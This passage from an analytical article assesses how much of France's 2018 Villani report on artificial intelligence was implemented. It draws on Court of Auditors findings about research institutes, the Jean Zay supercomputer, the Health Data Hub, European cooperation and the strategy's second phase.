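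The report's European proposals, as listed by Access Partnership, included shared data for an EU-wide industry, European rules on text and data mining, investment in components, and a partnership between France, Germany and Italy. Ezratty objected that the report did not develop such ideas. For a Franco-German robotics industry, it referred only to a European research project whose sole French participant was a CNRS laboratory in Toulouse. He thought this was very little on which to build an "Airbus of robots". German firms were already strong in industrial robots and hardly needed French help, while French humanoid robotics had largely come under Japanese ownership.

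Two older projects shaped Ezratty's doubts. He called Airbus a private initiative, which understates governments' role. It had combined existing aircraft makers against a clear rival, Boeing, and sold to airlines instead of the public. AI in 2018 had no comparable set of companies to combine. Quaero, a Franco-German search engine announced in 2005, seemed to him the likelier precedent. In his account, it became a collection of research grants for dozens of organisations, with no common product.

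### Brussels and Berlin

European Scientist shared the concern about scale and found the EU's own efforts weak. In March 2018 the European Commission invited experts to join an advisory group and promised a full strategy in the following months. It published the strategy in April, a few weeks after Villani's report. Pailhès told parliament that the French and European strategies were closely aligned, but the Commission had evidently begun work on its own before the French report came out. A French Senate report of January 2019 also examined European AI policy.

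By September 2019, Pailhès could point to Digital Europe, a proposed EU programme with €2.5 billion for AI, a billion more than France's own plan. It would support shared data and places to test new systems, both of which France had promoted after the Villani report. When a senator asked whether Europe was preparing an equivalent of the planned "Airbus of batteries", Pailhès named a future European supercomputer as the closest match. Europe still had no project for a common data platform.

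Germany was France's priority partner, and the two countries began with research. They agreed a roadmap and launched joint calls for projects, some on crisis management. In January 2020, Inria signed a framework agreement with Germany's AI research centre, DFKI. Ezratty had mocked DFKI two years earlier as a poor guarantee of European independence, because Google and Microsoft were among its shareholders. He also noted that it did applied research with industry, which could make it a useful partner for a French institute often better at making discoveries than at developing products.

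Industrial cooperation came later and remained modest. The two countries held a dialogue between their AI industries in January 2025 and shared a stand at the VivaTech trade fair that June. In August, their ministers included several AI measures in a joint economic programme. In November 2025, seven years after Villani had proposed a common robotics industry, the Court was still recommending a proper roadmap for the partnership.

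The Court found that France had struggled throughout the first phase to connect its strategy with the EU's, except to obtain funding, and that this had hindered long-term planning. It warned that pursuing European grants could even fragment a national strategy if each grant led to a separate short-term project. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found faults at the EU level too. In 2024 it criticised poor coordination between the Commission and member states, weak monitoring of results and too little private co-financing.

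Until 2024 the EU's main contribution was regulation, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Its financial ambition grew in February 2025, when the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, with a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. Much of the plan depends on the next long-term EU budget. The Court saw a better model for cooperation in the EU's AI factories, which give researchers and companies computing power and technical help. The Commission had drawn on the example of the Jean Zay supercomputer, where a team of engineers supports users.

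## How much of the report was carried out?

By November 2025, about a third of the Villani report's recommendations had still largely not been carried out, according to the Court of Auditors. This finding measures the government's strategy more than the report, since Villani had no power to carry out his recommendations.

### How the Court counted

The Court sorted the recommendations into three groups: those the state mostly carried out between 2018 and 2022, those it mostly carried out between 2022 and 2025, and those still mostly to be done, even if some work had begun. According to its summary, the Court used the report's own six themes. It based the sorting on the report and on information from the national coordinator for AI.

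The Court's result is a rough guide. The coordinator runs the strategy, so the Court relied partly on the official whose work it was assessing. It published a chart of the shares but no annex listing the recommendations in each group. The figure of a third also depends on how proposals are counted, since Ezratty counted 135 and the government's tracking table had about sixty lines. The Court asked whether the state had done most of what Villani proposed, so a scheme could count as carried out and still achieve little.

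### The 2019 hearing

Parliament had checked progress earlier, on 26 September 2019, when OPECST heard from Pailhès. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, Villani told his colleagues that the report had become a large colour-coded spreadsheet, which Pailhès kept up to date. While Villani was following the work closely, he had seen it sometimes move quickly and sometimes stall. There were some good surprises, he said, but messages got lost between administrations, and officials reopened funding decisions.

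Pailhès distinguished between checking that the state had launched an action and checking that the action had any effect. The spreadsheet tracked only launches. For example, the government could launch a call for research projects on time without attracting any scientists to France. Pailhès was working on ways to measure effects, and had made the most progress in research, where activity is fairly easy to track. He also wanted the policy to survive changes in fashion and political priorities, so he tried to make sure that ministries would complete the work whatever their ministers' advisers were doing.

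This system did not last. Pailhès left the post in November 2019, and the Court later found that officials had gradually stopped tracking their indicators. They did not agree on replacements until 2024. For several years, probably no one in government could have said how much of the report the state had carried out.

### The institutes

The government adopted few proposals as directly as the 3IA institutes. Ezratty had warned on Opinions Libres that they might become *usines à gaz*, or needlessly complicated systems, and he linked to a map of Tokyo's railways to illustrate how French research was organised. France already had Inria, the CNRS, the atomic energy commission (CEA) and several schemes that linked laboratories with companies, and more than half of Inria was working on AI.

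He was largely right about the complexity. An international jury chose the four institutes in April 2019, but the state signed their contracts only in the summer of 2020, and they did not really start until 2021. More than twenty bodies helped to run the first phase of the strategy, some of them without clearly defined roles. The Court also criticised the jury for looking at the proposed projects more than at the long-term strength of the universities behind them, which may be why the jury turned down Paris-Saclay, a major research university. Because AI moved quickly and the institutes started late, their research plans risked being out of date.

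The institutes still produced a good deal. They had 150 research chairs, and Inria estimated that in four years they brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria coordinated the research strategy, so it had an interest in a favourable estimate. The institutes also signed over a hundred partnerships with companies, but they were less successful at creating start-ups. Six were proposed and three were founded.

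In April 2023 the Court published an evaluation of the strategy's research component, which remains the most thorough study of any part of the first phase. It concluded that prioritising research had kept France from falling behind. The new centres were a real start for a field that France had not treated as a discipline in its own right, but they needed to cooperate more. Four years of funding was also too short, and comparable German centres could plan further ahead.

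The Court made seven recommendations in 2023. It later found that by late 2025 the ministries and Inria had carried out four, including clearer roles for the centres and a shared set of indicators, and another two in part. They had not acted on the remaining one, which was to forecast how many teachers and researchers with AI skills the country would need and to plan their training. That would have involved the whole education system, while officials could carry out the four completed recommendations mostly by reorganising what they already controlled.

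### Jean Zay

In June 2023, the government announced a further extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer, which more than tripled its 2022 capacity, to 126 petaflops. The government had paid almost all of the strategy's €40 million share by mid-2025, which was unusually fast for the second phase. Researchers who publish their work openly can use the machine for free.

The Court reported that even after the extension, users asked for more than five times the computing time available. People usually ask for more of a free service than it can provide, so this demand alone does not prove that the machine was too small. But training large language models requires far more computing power than most research did in 2018, and the state was already preparing a successor, Alice Recoque, for the end of 2026. It would perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, about eight times as many as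 the enlarged Jean Zay.

The extension also served one of the report's ecological aims. Jean Zay recycles enough heat to warm the equivalent of 1,500 homes near Paris. However, it was expected to use 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and return only 6.5 gigawatt-hours as heat.

### Pay and training

Villani proposed at least doubling the pay of early-career researchers, but Ezratty reported in 2018 that the proposal was already blocked because the government feared what other public employees might ask for next. The state funded individual chairs instead, including 43 outside the institutes in 2020. Only 8% of the chairs inside the institutes, about twelve people, were international. The Court judged that France had attracted fewer AI researchers from abroad than it had hoped, and some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with moving to France.

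In 2025 the gap between academic and private-sector pay was still a serious obstacle to academic careers. The IA Clusters could do little about this because their grants mostly pay for temporary contracts, which also makes it hard for universities to set up permanent degree courses.

The government did even less about training. In the first phase it launched none of the planned programmes below doctoral level, although the institutes did some teaching of their own. It also cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital technology in education, which the prime minister had announced in October 2021, after more than two years of preparation. The Court estimated that the cancellation delayed the organised use of AI in teaching by several years. Inria planned a national platform for adult training in digital skills but never found the money to build it.

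The second phase did include training. The IA Clusters aim to train about 102,000 people a year by 2030, up from about 39,000 in 2023. That would be 2.6 times as many in seven years, while Villani had wanted to triple the national total in three. Most of the new courses are for AI specialists. A government-commissioned review of universities estimated in July 2025 that its proposals for training everyone else would cost €300 million to €500 million over five years, which the state had not budgeted for.

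### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub shows how a proposal can count as adopted and still barely work. The state formally set it up in July 2019 and opened it early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic. The hub stored its data with a large American cloud company, which caused an outcry. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted that the data could not legally leave the EU, but that American intelligence services might still ask the company for access. The court required special precautions.

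The government promised to move the health data platform to a European provider within two years, but missed the deadline. In January 2022 it gave up asking the CNIL for permission to copy the main national health databases onto the platform, because it expected a refusal. The national health insurance fund had to handle researchers' requests instead, without extra staff or money. Each project also needed separate approval, and the process could take more than six months.

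A government-commissioned review concluded in December 2023 that France was still making too little use of its health data. In July 2025 the government launched a tender for a European host. The service was due to open in summer 2026, six years after the original dispute.

The Court thought the argument over hosting had crowded out everything else. Officials had not weighed the risks of an American host against the benefits to medicine, or compared the case with other sensitive data already stored on foreign clouds. That criticism of the government is fair, but the dispute also bears on the report's reasoning. Villani had counted on public trust to get people to share their data, and the government lost some of that trust by starting with an American platform.

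### From research to products

The "AI Challenges" programme kept Villani's four priority sectors and supported ten companies and seven public bodies. The economy ministry's enterprise department later found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. Nobody had rigorously tested whether the systems were robust enough for the job. The Court reported similar difficulties with a larger programme on medical diagnosis, which funded 17 projects. That programme slowed when its coordinators left, and several projects were still unfinished in June 2025.

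BLOOM, a language model from the collaborative research project BigScience, is a more striking example because the research succeeded. The Court considered BLOOM's performance similar to that of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the same generation. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, but nobody turned BLOOM into a comparable product. The Court attributed this to a lack of leadership strong enough to bring together companies and sufficient money after the research ended. Few organisations anywhere matched ChatGPT quickly, so better leadership might not have been enough.

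French officials and scientists consulted widely when they designed a new national research programme in late 2021, but they did not identify generative AI as a priority. Ezratty had described the underlying weakness three years earlier. He agreed with Yann LeCun that most new ideas in AI came from public research, but added that a country could produce the ideas while others made money from them. He thought the 3IA institutes repeated the old French mistake of believing that research leads naturally to innovation.

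Inria has since tried another approach with scikit-learn, a free machine-learning software library that the Court describes as the most widely used of its kind in the world. A programme that develops such software received €8 million under the strategy and uses a start-up, Probabl, to bring it into industry.

### The verdict on the second phase

The Court was most positive about research and generative AI. France rose from fifth place in 2021 to third in 2023 in one international ranking for research, training and infrastructure. At the start of 2023, only one French organisation was working on generative models, but within months about ten were. The number of French AI start-ups doubled between 2021 and 2025 to more than 1,000.

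It was much more critical of the government's attempts to spread AI beyond specialists, the phase's main aim. More than 20,000 people took part in the online sessions of IA Booster, the scheme for smaller companies, but only about 700 companies began an individual assessment and 120 then planned a project. Officials had also wanted to help companies test the resulting systems but could not afford to. The coordinator's own office considered the scheme's results mixed. When the government launched a new plan for businesses in July 2025, it said 13% of small and medium-sized companies were using AI.

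The state was also slow to use AI itself. From 2023 the strategy included no money for AI in public administration. An AI assistant built that year for staff at public service counters gave unreliable answers and did not trace its sources properly. Ministries were due to present new AI plans in June 2025 but did not, because the plans contained too little. The strategy did not fund school education, and the education ministry's own initiatives were small.

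### What can the report take credit for?

The government never produced a full evaluation showing how much of the report was carried out. It began the second and third phases of the strategy without one. The AI Commission, chaired by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, gave Macron a report in March 2024, but that report dealt mainly with the future and was not presented as an evaluation. The Court of Auditors asked for a thorough review of the main schemes since 2018 and a study of what the most competitive countries had done.

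Some of the government's actions can be traced fairly directly to the report. Villani proposed the institutes, the health platform and the national coordinator, and the government created all three within about two years. But the report was not the only source, because some of its proposals expanded on the 2017 France IA strategy. Villani's contribution was partly to present them to a president willing to fund them.

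France's position in research is harder to credit to Villani. Pailhès told parliament in 2019 that France and the United Kingdom had led Europe in research capacity before the strategy existed. AI work at the CEA, the CNRS and Inria also grew well beyond what the strategy funded, and since 2018 the national research agency has spent another €340 million on 720 AI projects through its ordinary grants.

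The start-ups owe even less to public money from the strategy. The main grant scheme for generative AI had paid out €9 million by mid-2025, while French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. The Court gave more weight to personal contact. The coordinator met many of the founders, often before they had set up a company or decided to build it in France. Many people in the field told the Court that this network of researchers, companies and investors was one of the strategy's main achievements. Most of them presumably belonged to the network themselves, but if they are right, the coordinator's post, which cost very little, may have been one of Villani's more useful proposals.

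AI also spread without the government's help. The Court cited a Microsoft study that placed France among the five countries where people use AI most, and it attributed this partly to informal channels. This use is not evidence that the report or the strategy worked, because the schemes meant to encourage it were so small.

Other ideas reappeared years after the government had dropped them. The labour ministry and Inria set up LaborIA, which studies how AI affects jobs, skills and relations between employers and staff. It resembles the public laboratory on work that Villani proposed, but received no money from the strategy. The ministry may have taken the idea from the report, or reached it independently once AI began to change people's work.
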